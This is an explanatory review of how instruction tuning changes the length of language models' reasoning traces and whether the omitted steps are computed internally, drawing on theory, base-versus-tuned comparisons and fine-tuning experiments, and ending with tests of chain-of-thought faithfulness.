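# Shorter reasoning traces after instruction tuning, and whether the missing steps happen inside the model

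## What instruction tuning changes, and what counts as a reasoning step

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer questions and follow requests. This further training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of instructions and responses. Many models write out some working before they answer, and researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

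An instruction-tuned model may write a shorter reasoning trace than its base model did on the same problem, or none at all. If the answer is still right, the model may have carried out the missing steps internally, written them elsewhere in its output, or skipped them. Some kinds of tuning lengthen traces instead.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because the text could plausibly be a list of questions. An instruction-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

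Instruction tuning brings this about with the same objective as before, next-token prediction, applied to different data. Developers put every example into a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's. They also mask the prompt, so that only the response counts. For a prompt x and a response y, training minimises

−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response alone. This has a direct bearing on trace length. If the example responses show full working, training makes full working more probable. If they consist of bare answers, it makes bare answers more probable, whether or not the model has any other way of doing the steps.

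Preference optimisation usually comes next. People or other models compare responses to the same prompt, and developers often fit a reward model to their choices. The standard reward model gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation is a simpler method that trains on the compared pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods act on whole responses and can change their length. Lambert notes that early systems produced longer responses on average, with marginal gains in preference rankings. The extra length may come from explanation or formatting, without any added reasoning steps.

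In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check judges the model's output, as Verma (2026) describes in *What Broke & Why*. Lambert gives the example of a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes seven additions and ends at 77; the program extracts the 77, compares it with the known answer and returns a reward of 1. The program does not score the additions. Training preserves them to the extent that they help the model reach 77, and Lambert reports that heavy RLVR training often leads models to write more tokens per response as their results improve. Some developers add a length penalty to limit this growth.

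The mix of training stages has changed over time. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used instruction tuning on about 10,000 examples, then a reward model and reinforcement learning. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe, describes how the field moved from instruction tuning alone to instruction tuning followed by preference tuning. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 recipe used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and then RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, started with more than 100,000 reasoning samples, followed by large-scale RLVR, another round of supervised training on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of mixed reinforcement learning. Several developers have since trained groups of specialist models and distilled them into one. A released model with "instruct" in its name may therefore have gone through stages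 that push trace length in opposite directions, and comparing it with its base model measures only their combined effect.

Models also differ in where they write the trace. Reasoning models write it between special markers and put the answer after the closing marker. Models without these markers put any working in the reply that the user sees. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish. DeepSeek V3 writes the poem at once, while R1 first writes several paragraphs about imagery, theme and rhyme. Some recent models have a switch for reasoning, or low, medium and high settings, so the same weights can produce traces of very different lengths.

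### Why a written step helps

Nearly all of these models are transformers. To produce a token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers in sequence. This forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations that depend on each other's results. The model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. Once it has written "8", the 8 is part of the input to every later pass, and the next operation can start from it.

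*Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) makes the argument with a simple calculation. If a task needs D operations in sequence and the model has L layers, with D larger than L, one pass can complete only L of them. A model that saves its progress in an extra token can complete another L in the next pass, so about D/L extra tokens are enough. The calculation simplifies by assuming that each layer performs exactly one operation, but it shows why longer sequences of operations push a model to write more tokens.

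Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, turned the intuition into theorems. They treat the model as a function f that reads a string and returns one token, which is then joined to the end of the string:

f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

The dot stands for joining. What such a model can compute depends on how many intermediate tokens it may write for an input of length n. With none, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of constant depth can solve. Under standard conjectures, this rules out some simple-looking tasks, such as following an arbitrary finite-state machine through a long input or deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a directed graph. Allowing a number of tokens proportional to log n adds little. A number proportional to n lets the model follow any finite-state machine, and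 a polynomial number lets it solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A more recent overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), finds that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

These theorems concern idealised transformers and inputs that grow without limit. They make it implausible that a model could do arbitrarily long calculations in a single pass. They do not settle whether it could do a few small sums that way, though a large model might well have enough layers for them.

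Experiments on trained models support the same conclusion. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest total through a grid. Without written steps, the model began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. With written steps, it was almost perfectly accurate. The researchers then changed single values in the middle of a trace. When they replaced a carried 2 with a 4 in the working for 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, so the later step used the written digit. But in multiplication by 1, the model tended to copy the other number and ignore the altered digit, which shows that a written value can have no effect on the answer.

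The number of tokens is also a poor guide to the number of steps. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), models that wrote only repeated dots before the answer matched chain-of-thought performance on certain tasks, because they still did useful computation internally at those positions. This gain is limited. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) explains that filler allows more parallel computation, whereas a chain of thought allows deeper sequential computation because the model attends to its own output.

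### One problem, four traces

A problem with four operations might ask a model to start with 3, add 5, double the result, subtract 4, and then triple it. The intermediate values are 8, 16 and 12, and the answer is 36. A model can present this solution in at least four ways.

| Form | What the model writes | Steps counted | Operations written | Intermediate values shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit steps | 3+5=8; 8×2=16; 16−4=12; 12×3=36 | 4 | 4 | 8, 16, 12 |
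| Composed steps | (3+5)×2=16; (16−4)×3=36 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Last operation of each pair | 8×2=16; 12×3=36 | 2 | 2 | 8, 16, 12 |
| Bare answer | 36 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none |

The first three forms follow a scheme from Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, who use it to study how models learn from compressed traces. They write a problem as a chain of operations applied to a starting value, f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(s₀)))), and call the number of operations in each written step the granularity, g. The quantities obey a simple rule:

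operations = g × steps.

Four operations count as four steps at a granularity of 1 and as two steps at a granularity of 2. The rule doesn't cover the bare answer, because it contains no written operation. A counter that looks for equations counts 0 steps in the bare answer, and one that counts lines or sentences counts 1.

The two middle rows get the same score although they leave out different things. The composed trace includes every operation but leaves out the values 8 and 12, which a reader can work out with a little mental arithmetic. The other trace gives both values but omits the addition and the subtraction. Something must have produced the 8 before the model wrote it, so this trace points to unwritten work, but it doesn't show what kind.

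Matsutani and colleagues call the third form "Implicit CoT", which describes the format of the written text. Others use nearly the same term for a process inside the network. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) use "implicit reasoning" to mean that the model computes the intermediate results in its hidden states, layer by layer, and writes only the answer. From here on, "implicit reasoning" refers to that internal process.

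Their example is 12 × 3, with the partial products 6 and 30 as the intermediate steps z between the question x and the answer y. A model with an explicit chain of thought produces z and then y, so it learns P(z | x) and P(y | x, z). A model with no chain of thought learns P(y | x) directly from questions and answers. A model with implicit reasoning also outputs y without writing z, but it computes y through internal states that stand in for z. The last two models both write only 36, so a reader can't tell them apart from the output.

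### What a shorter trace can mean

Suppose a base model solves the four-operation problem in four explicit steps and its tuned version writes a shorter solution. The simplest explanation is that the tuned model uses fewer words for the same steps. For example, "We begin with 3 and add 5, which gives us 8" becomes "3+5=8". If every step is shortened this way, the token count falls by more than half, but there are still four steps. This can be harmless: when Zhu and colleagues removed everything except numbers and symbols from their training traces, the resulting models did as well as or better than models trained on full sentences.

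The model may also have merged steps, as in the composed trace. Each written step then requires more computation, and the model can only do a limited amount per step. When Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring values in the grid problem, so that one step could require three times as many operations as before, accuracy held up for values of one or two digits but fell almost to zero for larger ones.

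Instruction tuning can move reasoning steps from the marked trace to the visible reply. For example, a tuned model may write nothing between its reasoning markers and set out all four equations in the reply. A script that measures only the marked trace would show a drop from four steps to zero, even though the model still wrote out every step.

Under internalisation, training has changed the model so that it computes 8, 16 and 12 in its activations and writes only 36. Omission produces the same output, but the model computes none of the three values, because it recalls the answer from a problem in its training data or uses a shortcut. One shortcut in this example is the formula 6x + 18, which gives the result of the four operations for any starting number x. A model that had learned this formula from many problems of the same form would get the right answer for every start, including 36 for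 a start of 3, without computing 8, 16 or 12, but it would fail if the problem changed to "subtract 5".

Finally, the output may have stopped too soon. A trace that reads "3+5=8; 8×2=16;" and ends at a token limit scores two steps, the same as a complete composed solution. A single limit for all problems would cut off the longest traces first. Matsutani and colleagues guarded against this by raising the limit with the number of operations, from 4,096 tokens for 25 to 44 operations up to 16,384 for 85 to 104.

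Step counts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. A fall from four steps to two is consistent with merging, the last-operation format, a cut-off, or moving half the working to the visible reply. A fall from four to zero is equally consistent with relocation, internalisation and omission. Other measurements are needed, such as the model's accuracy when it must answer immediately and direct readings of its internal states. More than one explanation can also be true of the same model. It might merge the easy operations, recall a familiar sum and still write out the hard step in full. An average over many problems would then combine several kinds of change into one number.

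## Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counted the reasoning steps that three versions of the same model wrote. The instruction-tuned version wrote about a third fewer than the base version. Other researchers have compared total tokens or accuracy in matched models, and their results depend heavily on how they prompted each model.

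### Step counts for one family of models

Sun and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The instruct version had gone through supervised instruction tuning and preference training. The third version, R1-Distill, was trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. All three solved problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They received the same prompt, which told them to begin each step with "Step" and a number and to put a marker before the final answer. All three used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

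| Version | Mean steps | Median steps | Responses with 3 to 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.6 | 6 | 33.4% |
| Instruct | 4.5 | 4 | 70.5% |
| R1-Distill | 6.9 | 5 | 52.1% |

R1-Distill has a higher mean than the base model but a lower median, so a minority of long responses must be raising its mean. The instruct model's traces are shorter by both measures. The prompt and decoding were the same, so the difference comes from the models' training, though the comparison covers only one model family at one size.

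The base model may have written more steps than the problems required. *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs* (Tang, Ou and colleagues, 2025) sorted a reworded version of GSM8K by the number of steps each problem needs, and found too few seven- and eight-step problems to analyse. The base model's mean of 6.6 written steps is therefore more than most of these problems need. Some of its steps were probably restatements, checks or repeats, and a model that drops those does not need to replace them with internal computation. The instruct model may also have merged several operations into one step, which would not show up in the step counts.

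Counting labelled steps in one model and sentences in another could also produce a large difference from formatting alone. When Sun and colleagues removed the formatting instructions and asked the instruct model only to think step by step, it still labelled its steps in 64.5% of responses, averaging 4.6 steps. In other responses it wrote separate lines, averaging 7.6, or a single block of text, averaging 7.7 sentences.

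The same researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the step number from a model's internal activations just before each "Step" label. Probes trained on one version usually worked on the others with over 90% accuracy, so the three versions represent their position in a solution in similar ways. But the probes only detect which step is about to begin, so they don't show whether the model has computed a value it never wrote down.

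### Token counts that depend on the prompt

In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) found that whether a tuned model writes more or less than its base model can depend on the prompt. They tested small programming models on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. The direct prompt contained only the problem. The reasoning prompt added a comment with an instruction to think step by step before implementing. Base models received plain text, and tuned models received their chat templates.

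| Model | Prompt | Mean tokens | Outputs cut off | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B base | Direct | 317 | 48.2% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B base | Reasoning | 253 | 38.4% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B instruct | Direct | 227 | 1.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B instruct | Reasoning | 339 | 9.1% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B instruct | Direct | 169 | 0.6% | 67.7% |
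| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B instruct | Reasoning | 171 | 0.0% | 65.9% |

The tuned Qwen model wrote 90 fewer tokens than its base model with the direct prompt and 86 more with the reasoning prompt. The second result might change with a higher token limit, since more than a third of the base model's outputs were cut off at 512 tokens. The counts also include the program itself, so they don't measure how much of each response was reasoning.

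The reasoning prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points but lowered the tuned model's by 15.2. Two other programming benchmarks showed the same pattern with smaller differences. In larger Qwen models, the prompt had no statistically significant effect on the tuned versions (−0.6 points at 7 billion parameters and +2.4 at 14 billion), while the base versions gained 16.5 and 28.7 points. The prompt barely changed the scores of DeepSeek's small model, with or without tuning, and it lowered the base version of CodeLlama-7B by 6.7 points. The opposite effects were therefore specific to one small Qwen model and may not apply to instruction tuning in general.

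Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that truncated outputs account for about 5 of the 15.2 points the tuned model lost. The reasoning prompt made truncation more than seven times as common, and none of the tuned model's truncated programs passed the tests. Among the programs that fit within the output limit, the share that passed fell from 66.7% to 52.3%, so most of the loss came from worse code. The researchers suggest that the base model treats the added comment as ordinary documentation, while the tuned model follows it as an instruction and writes explanations that interfere with the program. They couldn't check this against the developers' training data.

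With the direct prompt, the tuned Qwen model solved far more problems than its base model and used fewer tokens. This is weak evidence of unwritten reasoning, because a program is itself a written solution and nearly half of the base model's outputs were incomplete. Ghoshal and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations that could tell the two prompts apart within the first four layers, which shows that the activations reflect the request to reason. Neither this team nor Sun's tested whether a tuned model internally computes the steps that its base model writes out.

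### A large gap in accuracy

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. It measured accuracy by pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 responses is correct. It did not count reasoning steps.

On GSM8K without worked examples, the base model did better in seven of the eight pairs. The largest gap was for Llama3-70B, where the base model solved 90.8% of problems and the tuned version 58.2%. With eight worked examples in the prompt, those scores rose to 95.4% and 91.5%. The gap also narrowed in most of the other pairs, mainly because the tuned models improved. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend more on particular patterns in the prompt.

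However, they generated the two sets of responses differently. For base models they used chain-of-thought decoding, which Wang and Zhou introduced in 2024. It takes several of the most probable first tokens and continues greedily from each one, which produces a range of responses. According to Munjal and colleagues, this method showed that base models have substantial reasoning ability that ordinary decoding can fail to reveal. For tuned models they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, which allows so little randomness in the choice of tokens that most of the 20 responses will be almost the same.

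This matters a great deal for pass@20. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@20 = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

A model that is right on one attempt in five has about a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 20 independent attempts, but only a 20% chance if it gives the same response every time. A real model's attempts are never fully independent, but the base models still had much more opportunity to find a correct answer than their instruction-tuned versions. Munjal and colleagues leave testing with identical sampling methods to future work.

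Tuned models also had to put their reasoning and their answer into separate fields of a JSON object, a structured data format, while base models could write freely and a small language model then extracted their answers. The JSON requirement may have lowered the tuned models' scores by many points. In tests by Tang and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later tuned model of the same size, solved 96.4% of the plain GSM8K problems. The earlier model's 58.2% looks more like a result of the prompt and sampling than a limit on its ability.

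Some of the other results also need care. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores to two decimal places in six of the seven categories, which suggests a copying error in at least one row. On Math-500, a set of harder maths problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 under another. Some base models may still have an advantage, but the study gives little support for the idea that tuning removes reasoning, and it can't show whether tuned models write out less of their reasoning.

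### Tuned models that reason without being asked

In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more maths problems when the prompt contained worked reasoning or the sentence "Let's think step by step". Developers have since added worked solutions to their post-training data. Tang and colleagues compare the effect of this training to attaching a hidden reasoning prompt to every question.

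They tested this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. Explicitly asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference on GSM8K. Llama scored 96.4% without the request and 95.6% with it, and Qwen scored 95.5% and 95.7%. Asking for only the final answer reduced accuracy on the reworded problems from 94.7% to 38.4% for Qwen and from 95.0% to 46.3% for Llama. So these models were already writing out their working by default, and their accuracy depended on it.

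Llama's score would have been lower still if it had always followed the instruction, but it sometimes wrote out its reasoning anyway. When asked to answer "in the briefest way you can", it kept an accuracy of 93.1%, while Qwen fell to 38.7%. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues began the model's reply with the words "The answer is" and an opening for the number. Accuracy then dropped steeply as problems needed more steps, and both models solved fewer than 10% of six-step problems. These two 2024 models could not replace most of their written steps with internal computation. The experiment doesn't show whether tuning had made them better or worse at answering without a trace, because it included no base models.

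Further tuning can make models write out their reasoning even when the user asks for a short answer. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned both the Llama and Qwen models on responses that apologise for not giving a short answer and then work through the problem. When users asked for only the answer, accuracy on the original GSM8K rose from 47.0% to 95.8% for Llama and from 41.7% to 95.2% for Qwen.

Not every tuned model reasons by default, and the same model may reason on one task but not on another. On MedCalc, the tuned version of the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2 scored 38.0% with a direct prompt and 70.1% when Munjal and colleagues asked it to think step by step. The request should have helped much less if the model had already been writing full solutions. Some models don't write any working even on request. In *Can Reasoning and Image Description Enhance Yes/No Visual Mathematical Understanding?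 (2026)*, four vision-language models answered 338 maths questions with a prompt that asked for reasoning. LLaVA-NeXT-8B gave only its yes-or-no judgement every time, with a median length of two words, while the medians for the other three ranged from 97.5 to 187.5 words.

Later stages of training can add length too, as Lambert observed of early preference-trained systems. But in Sun's comparison, the instruct model wrote fewer steps than its base model despite preference training. If preference training lengthened its output, the effect was too small to outweigh the rest of its training, or it affected something other than labelled steps.

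Reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's written working. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) describes further reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on a Qwen model distilled from R1. The instruct model's responses to maths problems gradually became longer. The distilled model's responses started much longer, grew briefly and then shrank. Both models reached similar rewards. Their response lengths moved closer together, which suggests that whether training lengthens or shortens responses depends partly on how long they were before.

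### Other causes of a difference in length

A tuned model normally receives its input inside a chat template, which a base model has not learned to use. Researchers can give both models the same plain text, as Sun and colleagues did, or give each model its usual format, as Ghoshal and colleagues did. Both choices have drawbacks. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, used one format for all of them and acknowledged that this could disadvantage the tuned models. It then retested 21 tuned models with the chat templates they were trained on.

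Prompt format can have a large effect on a model's results, even when the weights are the same. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested how closely models' outputs follow a given probability distribution, with error measured from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had an average error of 0.317 with the base model's format and 0.540 with its own chat template. The task involves no reasoning steps, but the result shows that researchers should test a tuned model in both formats before they attribute a difference to its weights.

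Base models also tend to continue after they have answered. They might repeat themselves or start another question, and a simple token count would include that text. *Search-R1* (2025), which describes a method for training models to reason with a search engine, shows how much of a base model's output can be unnecessary. During the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, a Qwen2.5-7B base model's responses became much shorter while its reward rose slightly. The researchers attribute the change to the loss of filler words. Response length and reward then both increased significantly. Comparing the model after those 100 steps with its base version would have shown a large drop in tokens, but no sign that any reasoning had moved inside the network.

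The number of steps a model writes also depends on whether its thinking mode is on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B writes substantially fewer steps with it off. Tuned models also differ in their starting points. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), developers built Olmo 3 Instruct from a model already trained on reasoning traces, then trained it on new data without those traces.

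Contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data, could also shorten traces, because a model that remembers an answer can leave out the steps. To guard against this, Tang and colleagues changed the numbers and wording of the GSM8K problems. With no special prompt, their two tuned models scored about 95% on the new version, close to their scores on the original, so memory of exact answers explains little of their success when they write out their reasoning.

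Munjal and colleagues tested for memorised solution methods with problems that resemble those in Math-500 but need a different approach. On these problems, the tuned Qwen3-14B's score fell from 78.0% to 39.8% under one grader and from 84.4% to 68.1% under the other. The researchers link such drops to contamination. But the altered problems may simply be harder, and the researchers list scores on them only for tuned models, so the results can't show that tuned models rely on memory more than base models do.

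### The case against testing base models on reasoning

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers shouldn't treat a base model's output as an attempt to answer correctly. Pre-training teaches a model to produce likely text, which includes mistakes. A good textbook, for example, may present a wrong answer to explain the error. A base model that continues a multiple-choice question with "C" might go on to explain why C is wrong, but an automatic grader that reads only the letter would record a failure of reasoning. Developers select instruction-tuning examples because they fulfil the request, so Chan and colleagues consider correctness a fair measure for tuned models.

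A small experiment in logic supports the argument. "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch" together imply that Sam made dinner. But the same first sentence and "Sam made dinner" do not imply that Ann had lunch. A model could produce both the valid and the invalid conclusion by choosing the name that has appeared only once, then copying the words that came after it. Earlier research had identified circuits in language models that perform each of these two steps.

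Chan and colleagues created 7,600 valid and 7,600 invalid prompts and ran them on 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For most prompts of both kinds, most models gave the conclusion that the rule predicts. A few gave it less often, but these models tended to produce other invalid or irrelevant conclusions, for example by mixing up the two verbs. They conclude that the valid answers were by-products of a pattern in the text.

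The experiment shows that a process that ignores logic can reach a correct conclusion, but not that every correct answer from a base model comes from such a process. A rule that copies names can't solve varied arithmetic problems, and the base models in Munjal's study solved most of GSM8K, though with 20 attempts. Chan's argument is weaker when a base model reliably solves problems whose answers are hard to guess than when it fails, because a model that fails may have been continuing a different kind of document.

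Chan's experiment also included no tuned models, so it can't show that tuning removes the pattern. Tuned models can fail for a related reason. Qwen could solve nearly all of Tang and colleagues' problems when it could write freely, but when they asked for only the final answer, it usually complied and got the answer wrong. Its low score therefore reflected compliance with the request as well as ability.

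Chan and colleagues concede that pre-training data often contains instructions with correct answers, but reply that developers do not remove the faulty reasoning from that data. They also concede that base-model scores can help predict performance after post-training, and that some methods can make a base model follow instructions. They argue that researchers who use such methods must still show that the model was trying to answer.

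They also warn that a base model and its tuned version may not use the same internal mechanisms. The probes in Sun's study are limited evidence that the mechanisms are shared, since they usually worked across all three versions of Llama. But those probes identified only the position in a solution, so the models could still differ in how they compute each result.

By this argument, the number of steps a base model writes reflects the kind of text its prompt resembles. A textbook solution might have six short steps, and one from an online forum might have two. Part of the fall from 6.6 to 4.5 steps in Llama could therefore be a change in solution style. Worked examples in the prompt would give both models a clearer task, but Chan and colleagues note that models may copy the surface features of such examples. If every example had four steps, both models would probably write about four, and the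 difference the researchers wanted to measure could disappear.

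## Fine-tuning experiments with data that contain no reasoning

In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers train one model further on data they have chosen and run the same tests before and after. This gives better evidence of what shortened the traces than comparing two released models, which can't show which part of their training was responsible. Two teams have run such experiments, mainly with answer-only data, in which responses contain no reasoning trace. In the more recent study, three of four reasoning models stopped writing traces on the kind of question they had been trained on, but their accuracy rose.

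### How an example without a trace suppresses the trace

In instruction tuning, every token of an example response adds to the loss. Suppose a reasoning model gives the closing marker of its trace a probability of 0.001 right after the opening marker. If a training example has an empty reasoning block, the closing marker adds −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, to the loss. An answer token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1.

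The correction is just as lopsided. Before the model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score z and converts the scores into probabilities p. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is

p − 1 for the token in the example, and p for every other token.

Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its slope, so it raises the closing marker's score with a strength of 0.999 and lowers the score of whatever word usually begins the trace. These corrections add up quickly because the empty block is the same in every example. Training on examples with no reasoning block similarly makes the model more likely to begin with the answer.

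Learning to close the reasoning block does not involve the missing steps. The rest of the example trains the model to predict the answer without a trace, which could in principle lead it to compute more internally. But a model can learn to close the block long before it learns to answer well without a trace.

Google's Flan models, which helped establish instruction tuning, gave early evidence that reasoning examples matter. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of the training data or method at a time. Including chain-of-thought examples improved Flan-T5 XL's results on chain-of-thought tests, while other parts helped on other tests. The ablation measured performance, not trace length, so it can't show whether a model trained without those examples wrote fewer steps or worse ones.

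### Accuracy after further tuning

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a compressed version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, although the paper calls them "pre-trained", so the experiment measures the effect of further tuning, not the change from base model to assistant.

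They trained separate versions of each model on MedQA (questions from US medical licensing exams), CosmosQA (common-sense questions about short texts) and GSM8K (maths problems). They then tested every version on those three datasets and on MedMCQA (questions from Indian medical entrance exams). Only the GSM8K training examples contained reasoning steps. The team had first tried training on GSM8K questions with answers alone, but found it hard to improve accuracy that way. This is slight evidence that models do not easily learn to do the arithmetic internally from answers alone.

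The table shows percentage accuracy when models were prompted to give numbered steps. The scores come from the first version of the paper. The rows for models without further tuning are those scores minus the published changes.

| Model | Further tuning | GSM8K | CosmosQA | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 80.2 | 77.8 | 64.2 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MedQA | 69.8 | 62.2 | 57.4 | 80.6 |
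| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | CosmosQA | 50.8 | 61.8 | 16.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K, with steps | 67.8 | 74.8 | 51.8 | 80.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 74.8 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | MedQA | 60.4 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 79.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | CosmosQA | 70.2 | 79.2 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K, with steps | 73.0 | 77.0 | 71.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4 | None | 94.6 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4 | MedQA | 93.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 89.8 |
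| GPT-4 | CosmosQA | 93.4 | 84.2 | 87.6 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K, with steps | 91.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 89.0 |

Llama lost accuracy in all 12 combinations of training and test data. It did so again when the researchers repeated the training with smaller and larger adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained in place of the whole model. GPT-4's accuracy never changed by more than 2.8 points. Every score is a multiple of 0.2, which would fit a test of 500 questions. If so, a change of 1.2 points amounts to six answers. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller changes to their weights to learn a new task.

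The absence of steps in the data can't be the whole cause of the drop in accuracy. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 12.4 points after training on GSM8K problems with steps, slightly more than after training on MedQA without steps. The training runs also differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each update and was 20 times higher for MedQA than for GSM8K, and in dataset size, with 23,000 examples for CosmosQA and 6,470 for GSM8K. A controlled test would train the model on the same problems with the same settings, once with steps and once without.

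Two sample outputs show what went wrong in some cases, and fine-tuning did not shorten the trace in either. The first question is about a man who wears contact lenses and has pain and blurred vision in one eye. The original Llama wrote six steps about his history and symptoms. The version trained on CosmosQA wrote ten, nearly all repeating that he had pain and blurry vision and needed immediate attention. The second question is about a trader who buys bags of wheat for $20 each, pays $2 to transport each one, sells them for $30 each and makes $400 in total. The original model found a profit of $8 per bag and answered 50. The fine-tuned model left out the transport cost, got 40 bags, changed this to 29, and then kept repeating "He must have sold 29 bags".

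Output like this may explain why the table shows a MedQA score of only 16.0% for the version of Llama trained on CosmosQA. The MedQA questions printed in the paper have five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and a model that had only lost its medical knowledge should have done no worse. Many of this model's responses probably ended without an answer that the grader could use. After answer-only tuning, a model prompted for numbered steps may still write the steps but put no content in them.

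### Accuracy without written steps

Lobo and colleagues also asked the models to give only the answer. If fine-tuning had moved Llama's reasoning inside the model, its accuracy on multi-step problems should have stayed the same or improved under these prompts.

| Further tuning of Llama | GSM8K | CosmosQA | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 83.6 | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| MedQA | 19.1 | 79.0 | 58.4 | 78.5 |
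| CosmosQA | 30.4 | 90.0 | 50.1 | 68.2 |
| GSM8K, with steps | 65.0 | 82.5 | 54.3 | 70.8 |

On GSM8K, accuracy fell steeply after both kinds of answer-only tuning, but some of the supposedly direct answers probably contained working. GPT-3.5 scored 79.0% when asked for the answer alone and 74.8% when asked for steps, which would be odd if it had skipped the steps. Tang's Llama model, almost nine times larger than the one tuned here, scored below 50% on a similar request and still included some reasoning in its replies. The drop from 50.7% to 19.1% may therefore mean that the model stopped writing out its working, and the rise to 65.0% that it learned to write out more, with no change in how much it can compute internally.

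The medical results are more compatible with internal reasoning. After tuning on MedQA, Llama's direct accuracy on that dataset rose from 53.0% to 58.4%, while its accuracy with written steps fell from 64.2% to 57.4%, so the steps no longer gave the 11-point benefit they had before tuning. The model may have learned to weigh the symptoms internally, or it may have learned facts and patterns that lead straight to an answer while its written steps got worse. MedQA is poorly suited to distinguishing these explanations because its exam questions depend heavily on recall.

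### Whether the trace still affects the answer

A model can also keep writing steps that have little influence on its answer. Lobo and colleagues checked for this with three tests adapted from Lanham and colleagues (2023). In each test, they altered the trace, had the model answer again and recorded the match rate, the share of questions on which the answer stayed the same.

The early-answer test keeps only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. A high match rate suggests that the answer didn't depend on the later steps. For a single question, if the final answer first appears after step i of N, the researchers count i/N of the trace as faithful. The filler test replaces the later steps with dots, which removes their content but still gives the model extra token positions to compute in. A high match rate on this test suggests that the content didn't matter.

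In the paraphrase test, another model rewrites the later steps in different words but keeps their meaning. A high match rate in this test is a sign of faithfulness, because an answer that depends on the logic of the steps should stay the same when only the wording changes. In the first version of the paper, Lobo and colleagues treated high match rates as a sign of unfaithfulness in all three tests, but they reversed this for the paraphrase test in the revised version.

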